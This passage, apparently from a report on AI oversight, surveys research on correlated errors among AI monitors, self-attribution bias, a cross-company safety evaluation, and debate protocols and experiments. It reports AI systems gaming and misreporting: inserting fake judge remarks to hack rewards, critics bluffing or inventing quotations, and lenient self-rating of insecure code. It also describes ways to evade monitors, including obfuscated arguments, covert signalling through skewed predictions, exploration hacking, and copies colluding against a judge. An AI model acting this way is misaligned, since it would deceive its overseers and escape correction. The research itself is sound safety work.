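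False agreement depends on how often each monitor errs as well as on how much their errors overlap. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, as within a model family, both monitors miss 4.2% of harmful actions. If the correlation is 0.26, as across families, that falls to 3.3%, which is a useful improvement. But if the monitor from the other family misses 15% instead of 10%, both miss 4.3%, and the improvement disappears. A developer who picks a slightly worse monitor for the sake of diversity may therefore end up no safer.

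Individual pairs differed far more than families did. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% depending on the pair and the dataset, so it makes more sense to test particular pairs on the work they will do than to choose by brand. Live traffic has no answer key, so Gorbett and colleagues suggest showing both models a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, and a tester can detect it without knowing which claim is true. This gives a minimum for false agreement but can miss most of it, because the test can't distinguish two models that confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one from two models that are right.

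The models gave these verdicts without step-by-step reasoning, which real monitors often use, and judging simple claims is easier than spotting sabotage in a long transcript. The study also left out the leading proprietary models, but Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Kohli that a panel of nine leading models is equivalent to only about two independent judges. In the formula for the effective number of overseers, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44.

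The three-judge panels that Laddha and colleagues assembled fit this pattern. The best panel, which combined two of Microsoft's Phi models with one of Alibaba's Qwen models, beat the best single judge by 0.06 points. The worst of the ten panels scored 88.8%, below the best single judge's 89.55%. The top judges also shared a weakness. They were right 92–97% of the time on mathematics but only 76–80% on a test of common sense, even though every judge was given the reference answer.

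Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, found that monitors that read the same evidence tend to fail together, whichever company made them. Giving monitors different evidence may therefore matter more than getting them from different companies.

### Do models go easy on their own work?

If models were lenient towards themselves, there would be a case for using a monitor from a different company, even if both companies' models had identical blind spots. Goel and colleagues tested whether models are lenient more broadly, towards models similar to themselves. Nine judge models marked written answers from 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. The researchers used multiple-choice results on the same questions to measure each model's actual accuracy. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller sibling, Qwen2.5-7B, as correct, and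 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%.

All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, whichever company had made them. The correlation between a judge's marks and a model's similarity to that judge averaged 0.84. Some of that correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but after the researchers corrected for accuracy, it was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

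Much of this apparent favouritism may be shared error. A judge without an answer key relies on its own answer, so when it shares a model's mistake, it marks the mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues found the same effect on Helm, where judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company. If shared error is the cause, a monitor from another company helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes, and the evidence on whether it does is not encouraging.

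Another bias does depend on authorship. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to rate the same action in two settings. In one, the model had just taken the action, or appeared to have done so, and was asked to rate it in the same conversation. In the other, the action appeared in a new conversation as something to assess.

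Models were more lenient when they rated their work in the conversation where they had produced it than in a new one, particularly if the work was bad. In one test, they wrote repairs for real software bugs and then rated them. In a new conversation, a repair that worked outscored one that didn't 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when the model wrote and rated the repair in the same reply. In another setting, the bias made a monitor five times as likely to approve insecure code. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the disclosure of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when it had apparently made the disclosure itself. Letting models reason more did not reliably reduce the bias.

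The bias was weak or absent when a different model had produced the action, but the new conversation also removed it. This makes the result a weaker argument for a competitor's monitor than it first appears. Telling a model that it had written something did not produce the bias. It came from the structure of the conversation, which a developer can change at almost no cost.

Starting a new conversation may not remove every kind of bias. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier work which found that GPT-4 could recognise its own writing and that this recognition was linked to preferring it, and other work in which models preferred text from related models. In their own results, the bias largely disappeared when monitors judged examples written by other models or people. Developers often test monitors on fixed sets of such examples, so a monitor that checks its own work can pass the test and do worse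 in use. Nothing in these experiments required the models to have hidden aims, and whether a model would deliberately protect another is a separate question.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in each other's models

The nearest thing to a trial of rival developers as overseers took place in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's released models and published the results. They did this once, and neither company monitored the other's live traffic.

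OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models. It tested the Claude models through a public interface, after Anthropic had relaxed some outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. The Claude models were generally good at obeying a developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them, but worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to talk them out of their safety training. In tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best overall.

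In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's models declined less often but made up more answers. OpenAI credited the Claude models with recognising their uncertainty but complained that so many refusals made them less useful. The two companies had evidently struck different balances between false answers and needless refusals, and a rival's monitor would reflect its maker's preferences on such matters.

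In its half of the exercise, Anthropic also judged some of its rival's models favorably. It found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be aligned as well as its own models or better, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, a business news report. It found some "concerning behavior" in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. OpenAI replied that these weaknesses generally matched what it was already working on. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but if that is true, Anthropic confirmed more known problems than it found new ones.

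Anthropic did add unfamiliar tests. Some covered subjects that OpenAI had not prioritised, such as whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior", and OpenAI said these were valuable. This kind of diversity comes from the people who decide what to look for, so a company could probably get some of it by running a competitor's tests with its own monitor.

Unfamiliarity also made the results harder to trust. In one test, OpenAI replayed to the Claude models conversations that people had found while searching for ways to make OpenAI's own models misbehave. The Claude models did well, as OpenAI expected, because nobody had searched for their weaknesses. In another test, they appeared to do worse than o3 until OpenAI accounted for its automatic grader's mistakes. OpenAI warned that differences in access and its greater familiarity with its own models made a fair comparison difficult.

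Neither company seems to have exaggerated the other's faults. But both knew that each was about to publish a report on the other's models, which is a good reason for restraint. A competitor might show less restraint if it monitored a developer that couldn't report on it in return.

### What a competitor would get to read

A monitor has to read the transcripts of the model it oversees, and developers have good reason to keep those from competitors. According to GovAI, agents inside AI companies do safety research and help train models, so their transcripts could show a rival how the company builds its products. The hospital's transcripts would contain patients' records.

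The developer could run the competitor's monitor on its own computers, so that no transcript leaves the company. If the monitor is proprietary, though, the competitor must trust the developer with its weights, which are probably worth more than the transcripts. An openly published model avoids this problem because anyone can download it. The developer would still benefit from any difference in blind spots, but only the developer would see the alarms. The competitor couldn't expose the faults its monitor found, despite its commercial motive to do so, because it would never learn about them.

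Another option is to bring in human evaluators. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that independent evaluators working inside a developer can have deeper access under stronger security controls. It lists the monitoring of internal agents among the areas they should cover from the start. They would test the developer's monitor, which may well still be built from the developer's own model, so they could tell the company and the public how much it misses.

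A developer that rents a competitor's monitor through a public interface typically gets its written verdicts but cannot read its internal representations. In Gorbett and colleagues' study, using probes to read those representations reduced false agreement by about four percentage points, while mixing model families reduced it by at most one point. The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on labelled examples, while the models answered without them. Still, a developer that can afford only one improvement might do better to add a probe to a monitor it already has.

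A second monitor from a competitor would also be expensive. Having a model of similar size read every transcript would roughly double the computing needed for monitoring, and the developer would have to pay the competitor's prices. Sending the competitor only the transcripts flagged by the in-house monitor would save money, but the second monitor would then never see what the first one missed. Checking a random sample would be cheaper than checking everything and would show roughly how much the in-house monitor misses, but harmful actions that the in-house monitor missed outside the sample would still go through.

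A small, cheap monitor would cause a different problem. Kim and colleagues found that judges underrate models more accurate than themselves, because a judge marks right answers as wrong on questions it gets wrong itself. At the hospital, the monitor would block correct actions whenever the model was right about something the monitor got wrong.

A competitor might also gain from blocking harmless actions, since each block wastes the developer's time and a well-publicised fault could drive away its customers. The hospital or a regulator could check for this by planting harmless actions among the real ones and counting how many the monitor stops. This works for routine actions that everyone agrees are harmless. It would help less in disputes over whether a new model is too dangerous to release, where a competitor would gain most from a delay.

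Many people who work on AI evaluation would rather prevent conflicts of interest than police them. In September 2026 more than 100 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asking that embedded evaluators not belong to leading AI companies, do no other significant business with them and accept no payment that depends on their findings. The letter is about evaluators, but if the same conditions applied to monitors, no leading developer could supply a monitor to another. An independent firm that sold only monitors could meet the condition on ownership, but its income would still come from the developers it monitored, and it might lose a contract if its monitor raised too many alarms.

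## How is debate between two AI systems meant to help a weaker judge?

Any monitor has to work out for itself whether an action is harmful. Debate gives the overseer the easier task of judging which of two stronger AI systems has won an argument. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train models on questions too hard for people to judge directly.

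Both debaters see the same question, and each states an answer. Neither is assigned a false answer to defend, and they may both give the same answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the debater that gave the most true and useful information. Only one debater can win, so each gains by exposing the other's errors.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that the debaters expect to settle the question, rather than a full list of pros and cons. The method depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

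### Ten halvings

Suppose a judge must decide the total of 1,024 numbers but has time to look up only one of them. The true total is 51,200, but the proposer, the debater that defends an answer, says it is 51,300. The rules also require the proposer to state the totals of the first 512 numbers and the last 512. The judge can easily check whether these add up to 51,300, so the proposer says 25,600 and 25,700.

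At least one of those totals must be wrong. The opponent, which has added up the list itself, says the error is in the second half. The proposer must now split that half in two and give a total for each set of 256 numbers, and at least one of these totals must be wrong too. After ten halvings, only one number is left, and the proposer is committed to a claim such as "the 700th number is 150". The judge looks up that number, finds 50, and the proposer loses.

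A liar could spread the error by overstating each half by 50, but the opponent could then challenge either wrong total. If the proposer told the truth throughout, the judge will find a correct number at the end, whichever halves the opponent picks. The judge needs only ten additions and one look-up, and a list of a million numbers would take only twenty halvings. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers up to an enormous limit. Their judge checks the additions and then tests whether one number is prime.

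### What the PSPACE theorem promises

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the work grows with the problem's size. A problem is in the class P if a computer can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as the square or cube. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, even if finding one is hard, as with sudoku. In Irving and colleagues' analogy, a judge working alone can handle problems in P, and a judge who sees one AI system's answer and supporting evidence can handle problems in NP.

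An opponent also helps the judge assess claims that are hard to support with evidence because they cover too many cases. For example, the claim that White can force a win from some position in a board game covers every possible reply by Black. In a debate, the opponent supplies Black's best reply, and the judge can ignore the rest. Each further round handles one more step in a claim of the form "there is a move such that, whatever the reply, there is a move such that...".

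If the number of rounds can grow as a fixed power of the question's size, debate covers a class called PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on turns. By the theorem, for any problem in PSPACE there is a fast judge who reaches the right answer when both debaters play optimally.

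Optimal play means neither debater ever overlooks a winning argument, which could take more computing power than any real machine has. The judge in the theorem is a program that never makes a mistake, but human judges favour conclusions they already believe and may not be able to follow a step full of unfamiliar concepts. In the halving example, misreading one number would reverse the verdict on the whole list. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and leave it to experiments to find out whether people are good enough judges. The next section covers those experiments.

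### When neither debater can find the flaw

The opponent won the argument about the list because it could work out which half was wrong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happens when the opponent can't do this. The paper calls the result an obfuscated argument, one that both debaters know is flawed, though neither can find the flaw.

One of their examples uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it is not prime, so it must have smaller factors, but nobody has published them. A dishonest proposer could claim that it has none, then divide the smaller numbers into ranges and claim that no range contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but the opponent would have to find a factor to know which. The opponent can only guess a range, which the proposer then splits again. This repeats until the judge checks a single number, which is almost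 certainly not a factor, so the dishonest proposer wins.

The judge can't just take an opponent's word that there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest opponent can say the same about an honest argument. Either way, the judge sees a long argument in which almost every step anyone checks is right. Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge could learn to reject this particular trick, because testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. But in human debates about physics problems, they found versions that were harder to recognise.

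A general way for a debater to defend a doubtful answer is to pick a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues from that claim to the answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough plausible falsehoods to support almost anything.

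Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust essentially only conclusions that the debaters could have verified in full. This excludes many conclusions that an expert may rightly be confident in because of long experience, but can't justify in steps that a layperson could check.

### Writing the whole argument out

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) accept this limit and try to reduce the judge's work as much as it allows. The proposer writes out its whole argument in steps small enough for a person to check. The opponent identifies one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest opponent can find the flaw by reading through the argument, so obfuscation no longer works.

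Under some debate protocols, an honest debater can provably win with little more computation than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements needed stays the same however long the argument is.

People disagree about many judgements, so another version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose an AI system is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and it excludes one study as flawed. It must also predict what share of people would agree with that decision, say three in four. If the opposing system disputes the prediction, human raters judge the question, and the first system wins only if the share who agree is close enough to its prediction. The honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises that figure.

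The conclusion must not be too sensitive to such predictions. If changing each prediction by one percentage point could change the probability of the final answer by up to K percentage points, the number of human judgements needed grows with K².

A harder condition to meet is that somebody must write out the argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a version of a computation that humans can check may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even if the system's own version is short. For a large piece of software, the checkable version would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

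### Making the prover find the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to arguments that nobody writes out in full. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, states how probable each one is. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its estimate is too high or too low. In the next round the prover splits that subclaim, and a person judges the final subclaim. The prover scores when it is right about the direction of the estimator's error, and scores more when the error is larger.

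Suppose a dishonest prover splits the possible factors of a number into ten ranges and claims of each that it contains no factor. One claim is false, but neither the prover nor the estimator knows which, so the estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true claim, on which the estimate is only ten points too low. If it hides the flaw the same way in the next round, the estimate will probably be only one point off. A prover that can't find the flaw in its own argument therefore gets almost no reward.

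An honest prover must be able to answer all its own subclaims, and its argument must be stable, which means that small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must change with probability at most ρ × ε, for some modest number ρ.

Suppose a drug counts as effective if most of 99 studies support it, and 66 do. To overturn that majority, 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong, about a quarter, so ρ is about 4. If the conclusion required all 99 studies to be right, a single error would overturn it, and ρ would be 99.

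An honest prover that meets both conditions can win against any estimator. If the prover is dishonest, some estimator with moderately more computing power can keep its score low, whether or not the argument is stable. The protocol also rejects correct arguments that are unstable, so it errs towards false blocks rather than unsafe approvals. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined stability wrongly in an early version of the paper, which left an error in the main theorem. Three researchers found and corrected the error, and are now co-authors.

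The guarantee against dishonest provers holds only on average over many questions, so a liar may still succeed on a few. The estimator's winning strategy may also depend on the prover's, which makes that strategy harder to learn in training. The protocol also takes a lot of computation, because the bound on the estimator's computation grows at least eightfold with every subclaim added to a split.

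### How many checks a liar can survive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removed both weaknesses while covering the same class of problems. In its protocol, the proposer splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The opponent then calculates ρ from the structure of the argument. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the proposer loses at once. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, using weights from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

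The opponent doesn't need to know where the flaw is, because it can pick a claim to challenge at random. If the proposer says that 66 of the 99 studies support the drug when most do not, at least 17 of those 66 claims are false, so a random pick finds a false one at least a quarter of the time. If a random pick succeeds with probability at least 1/ρ at each layer of subclaims, one run of the debate through d layers catches a liar with probability at least 1/ρ^d. Three layers that each split a claim into 99 produce 970,299 claims at the bottom, but one run still catches a liar at least one time in 64, and about 290 runs raise the chance to 99%.

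The odds are much worse for the list of 1,024 numbers. A total is certain to be right only if both halves are, so ρ is 2 at each of ten layers, and a random path finds the error only one time in 1,024. An opponent that couldn't tell which half was wrong would need about 4,700 runs for a 99% chance of catching the liar, so checking every number would be quicker. Ten halvings were enough only because the opponent could do the sums.

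For arguments under the limit, honesty is each debater's best strategy on each individual question, whatever the other debater does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better on the same argument if it treats human judgement as a black box that it can query but not look inside, because the opponent and the judge will still need a number of checks proportional to ρ^d. Further progress would therefore require a new assumption about how people judge or about the debaters' limits.

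The proof also assumes that the judge is always right about the claims at the bottom. If human judges wrongly rejected 1% of true claims, an honest proposer would have about a 95% chance of losing at least one of 290 runs. A practical version would have to count losses instead of treating a single loss as proof of a lie.

### Can debaters learn what the judge wants?

These theorems show when a judge can recognise a right answer. But debate is a training method, and Lechner, Pathak and colleagues argued in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (November 2026) that theory should also cover whether the debaters can learn to give right answers. Learning is central in their view because they expect an advanced AI system's main advantage over people to come from what it has learned about the world rather than from raw computation.

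In this model, questions arrive one at a time. For each one, the proposer gives an answer, the two sides argue, and the judge delivers a verdict. The debaters don't know the judge's standards at first, and they see only the verdict, never the true answer. On some problems of this kind, debaters that each try to win can never learn to answer correctly, but debaters that cooperate can do so after a fixed number of mistakes, because they can choose arguments that help them learn from the verdict.

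This poses a difficulty for a method that depends on rivalry, though Lechner and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean working together to discover the truth, not colluding against the judge. The result shows only that such problems exist. It is not yet known whether they resemble the training of real language models.

The judge's mistakes may matter more in practice. In ordinary machine learning, if a small share of the feedback is wrong, a good learner's error rate eventually falls to about that share. Lechner and colleagues construct debate problems where each wrong verdict can cause many wrong answers, so a judge who is rarely wrong could still train a model that is often wrong.

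Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can often win a correct verdict with any of several true arguments, and may choose the one that serves another purpose. For example, a debater might correctly argue that a drug is safe, but choose evidence that also makes its manufacturer look good.

In the 2023 protocol, the judge rejects a prediction only if it is wrong by more than a set margin, so a debater can skew every prediction slightly in one direction without losing. The information it conveys this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues study this tactic and propose checking for small errors that persist in one direction, which limits it but does not eliminate it.

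### What a safety case must also show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what one would need if it relied on debate. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, perhaps by faking results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, for perhaps twelve hours at a time, and sends back a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The developer would have to defend four claims:

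1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game about as well as it can. The main threat is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain winning arguments so that training never reinforces them. Nobody yet has a reliable way to rule this out.
2. Good play leads to correct answers nearly all the time. Obfuscated arguments must fail, and most of the arguments that matter must be stable. Human judges must also be free of serious bias, because training can average out random errors but not systematic ones. So must the model that imitates those judges to save their time.
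3. The error rate stays low once the system is in use. Buhl and colleagues would keep debating the agent's work and retraining it throughout.
4. The remaining errors cannot add up to a disaster. Sabotage must require more bad actions than the agent could take before the next reset, even if it used every error as harmfully as possible.

The fourth claim rules out many uses. An agent that can change patients' records might do irreparable damage with a single action, even if its average error rate is low. Even for the research agent, Buhl and colleagues say the argument is not strong with current techniques.

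The second claim also has gaps. A debater could use one term in different senses in different subclaims, so that each subclaim is true but the conclusion is false. Cross-examination can expose this. The opponent questions a separate copy of the debater that doesn't know which part of the argument is in dispute, and looks for inconsistent answers. Prover-estimator debate doesn't include cross-examination, though Buhl and colleagues hope that later protocols will combine the two.

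### Are two copies of one model rivals?

Irving and colleagues suggest using the same weights for both debaters to keep them evenly matched, because a much stronger debater might tell lies that the weaker one couldn't refute. They also suggest letting each debater read the other's internal activity, which would make a deliberate lie easy to detect, though not necessarily easy to refute.

In a debate, two copies of the same model act as rival overseers, and their opposed rewards give them something like the personal motives that Madison wanted officials to have. But the rewards shape the model only during training. If the trained model has acquired some goal beyond winning debates, both copies share it, and they may advance it better by cooperating against the judge.

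The copies also share every blind spot. Debate can expose a lie that the opponent recognises, but neither copy has any reason to challenge a false claim that both accept as true. A debater from another company might challenge it, although the evidence on shared errors suggests that it would often make the same mistake. It might also be much stronger or weaker than its opponent, which would make the debate lopsided.

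There may be no opponent after training. Irving and colleagues note that a trained model can give its answer without a debate. In the 2023 protocol, the opponent remains and users trust an answer unless the opponent objects, but no person judges the dispute.

In either case, the developer trains both copies, chooses the judge and can switch the debate off. The debate may restrain a model that would deceive its developer, but a developer who wanted the model to deceive the hospital could reward both copies for deceiving it.

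## What have experiments on debate found?

In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges who could not read a story that the debaters could quote from. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found weak or mixed gains that year when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, according to the review in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). Four experiments from 2026 show more clearly when an opponent helps a judge and when it misleads one.

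### Training a model against its judge

A developer without an answer key can have one AI system judge another's answers and use the verdicts as rewards. The trouble is that the model learns whatever wins approval, including ways to exploit the judge's mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether an opponent prevents this. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the kind of training just described.)

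In one experiment, researchers trained a model of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions and was kept unchanged throughout. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems on its own. The model being trained started slightly below that rate and soon passed it.

In the baseline, the judge read a solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The model's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In debate, the same model also played a critic, which wrote an objection before the judge voted. The critic's reward was the share of votes against the solution. The researchers used the true answers only for measurement.

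Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The model had learned to insert fake remarks from the judge or a critic into its solutions. By 30% of the way through training, about nine in ten solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak.

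That peak was only modestly higher. The model solved 74.7% of new problems with debate and 72.6% without it. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, which is 4.7 points above the result without debate, and debate's gain of 2.1 points was about 45% of that. These figures are less certain than they look because the 77.3% comes from a single training run and the statistical analysis treats repeated attempts at a problem as independent.

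The stability matters more than the two points because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked, and so wouldn't know when to stop the baseline training. Two simpler remedies also failed. When the judge compared pairs of solutions, the model exploited the judge faster than before. When the model had to write its work in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then dropped quickly.

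### The critic can cheat too

The critic also earns its reward by persuading the judge. In early runs, which had no length limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long text. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but left the critic too little room to explain some subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think players in debate training will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

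The critic became unfair despite the word limits. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, and it raised quibbles such as whether a problem involved real or complex numbers. Critics instructed to attack ended up behaving the same way. Madison thought officials needed personal motives as well as written duties, but in this case the critic's motive overrode its instructions.

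Rewards also overrode the researchers' instructions to give wrong answers. The model complied at first, sometimes clumsily ("Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer"), but training still brought it to about the same peak accuracy as before. This is a mild test, since an instruction is probably easier to override than a goal the model acquired in training.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. The critic now invented quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the model reply to the critique had made no difference with the normal judge, but it brought the weakened judge's accuracy nearly back to the normal level.

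Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. They found that accuracy rose while the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model in that experiment could already solve most of its problems, so the researchers had to restrict its reasoning to leave room for improvement. That may explain why the results differed, but Kenton and colleagues did not test this.

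In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) sampled many answers and kept the one the judge liked best, a substitute for training that takes less compute. More rounds of debate reduced exploitation of the judge, but choosing the critic's replies in the same way had no measurable further effect. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, by contrast, a critic that didn't learn alongside the model was no better than having no critic. Perhaps picking the best of many samples finds fewer new ways to exploit the judge than training does, so a fixed critic can keep up.

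### When a critic is worth having

Elasky and colleagues measured how well a weaker model could judge a stronger model's answers, without training either one. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles in which the solver must work out the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. The judge could see the problem and the answer. In consultancy, the stronger model argued for its own answer. In debate, a second copy of that model could agree or disagree.

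Their score, macro-F1, averages how well the judge handles correct answers and how well it handles wrong ones. If 70% of answers are correct, a judge that approves everything is right 70% of the time but scores only 41 out of 100. The last two columns of this table show how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the answer themselves.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
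|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +7.3 to +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The small changes in the bottom two rows could be due to chance. The range in the third row comes from two versions of the judge's instructions, and Elasky and colleagues regard the lower figure as the safer estimate. In the three pairings that improved, unsafe approvals fell by 7 to 10 percentage points and false blocks hardly changed.

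Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when shown only the answer. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better at this than the judge.

The judge must also check what the critic says. If the critic claims that a program fails on a certain input, a good judge works through the program with that input, while a poor one just weighs the critic's disagreement as an opinion. In the gpt-oss pairing, the judge checked much less once it had a critic, which resembles the shirking that Sagan described among guards.

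Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so either might be the one that matters. *When does debate help a weak judge* (2026), a later version of the findings, adds mathematics problems and describes the condition more simply, as a minimum level of ability in the judge. In all five pairings, the critic and the judge came from the same company. A reader suggested in the discussion of the 2026 paper that such a critic might miss the same errors as the judge, and the team planned to try critics from other model families.

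Nearly all of the benefit of debate came from a single critique. Judges who saw only the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time as judges who also saw the later arguments. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant used more computing but still did not match debate. The benefit therefore seems to come from having someone free to disagree, rather than more text to read.

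In the successful pairings, judges who saw the critic scored within three points of the critic itself, so they had largely adopted its opinion. This is fine if the critic is honest. Nobody had rewarded these critics for winning, and they could agree with a good answer. A critic that has learned to bluff, as Kenton and colleagues' critic did, would be much less safe to follow.

### Can people tell who is right?

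Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 judgments from people on ten scientific and technological subjects. One question was about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true answer was that the government had banned it, which held back an existing market. The false answer was that the government had paid for exploratory research and then decided such flights weren't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of these answers, in three turns of up to 100 words.

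People answered the question, read the debate and answered again. Of the 92 people in the main test, 38 (41.3%) were right beforehand and 53 (57.6%) were right afterwards. Of the 54 who began with the wrong answer, 19 switched to the right one. Only 4 of the 38 who began with the right answer gave it up.

In consultancy, one copy of Claude argued for an answer the researchers had assigned, which could be right or wrong. People were about as likely to abandon a right answer (18 of 41) as a wrong one (16 of 39). Accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Having an opponent therefore made people much less likely to be persuaded to abandon a right answer.

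The final accuracy is less impressive than the rise, because the debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing. After reading the debate, 53 of the 92 people answered correctly and more than two in five were still wrong. Random guessing would produce at least 53 correct answers about 9% of the time.

People who judged debates between two AI systems did no better than guessing in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026). Each of 369 participants read a debate about a detective story that they never saw. One system accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect. Participants earned an extra 50 cents if they picked the system that accused the culprit.

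In most of the debates, the researchers had an AI system rewrite one side's arguments to exploit a weakness in human judgment. It might make them needlessly long, use legal or forensic jargon, commit logical fallacies, or keep returning to facts from the opening statements. The rewritten side was telling the truth in some debates but not in others.

The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side, whichever side that was (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Padding had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, and fallacies the smallest, at 7.1, but the samples were too small to establish an effect for any one technique. Only 30% of the people who read a manipulated debate correctly named the manipulated side. Those who did sided with it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

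Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges and had not backfired with any, so the 8.6 points don't measure the effect of ordinary bad arguments. But a debater would also keep whatever worked during training, and it would have far more attempts, so a trained manipulator could well have a larger effect.

The debates that nobody manipulated are perhaps more worrying. Of the 72 people who read one, 37 picked the culprit. Readers were right 75% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 32% when the accuser spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to speaking order, but the order was fixed within each of the four stories, so the two in which the accuser spoke first may have been easier. However, the AI judges did better on the other two.

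### Panels of judges

Individual readers were right 58% of the time, and panels did somewhat better. After their experiments, Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate into 72 panels of three. A majority vote gave the right answer in 31 panels before the debate and 45 (62.5%) afterwards. When the researchers gave more weight to confident people, the figures were 33 and 47 (65.3%). This last result was the best for people in the study, but it was only two panels better than a simple majority.

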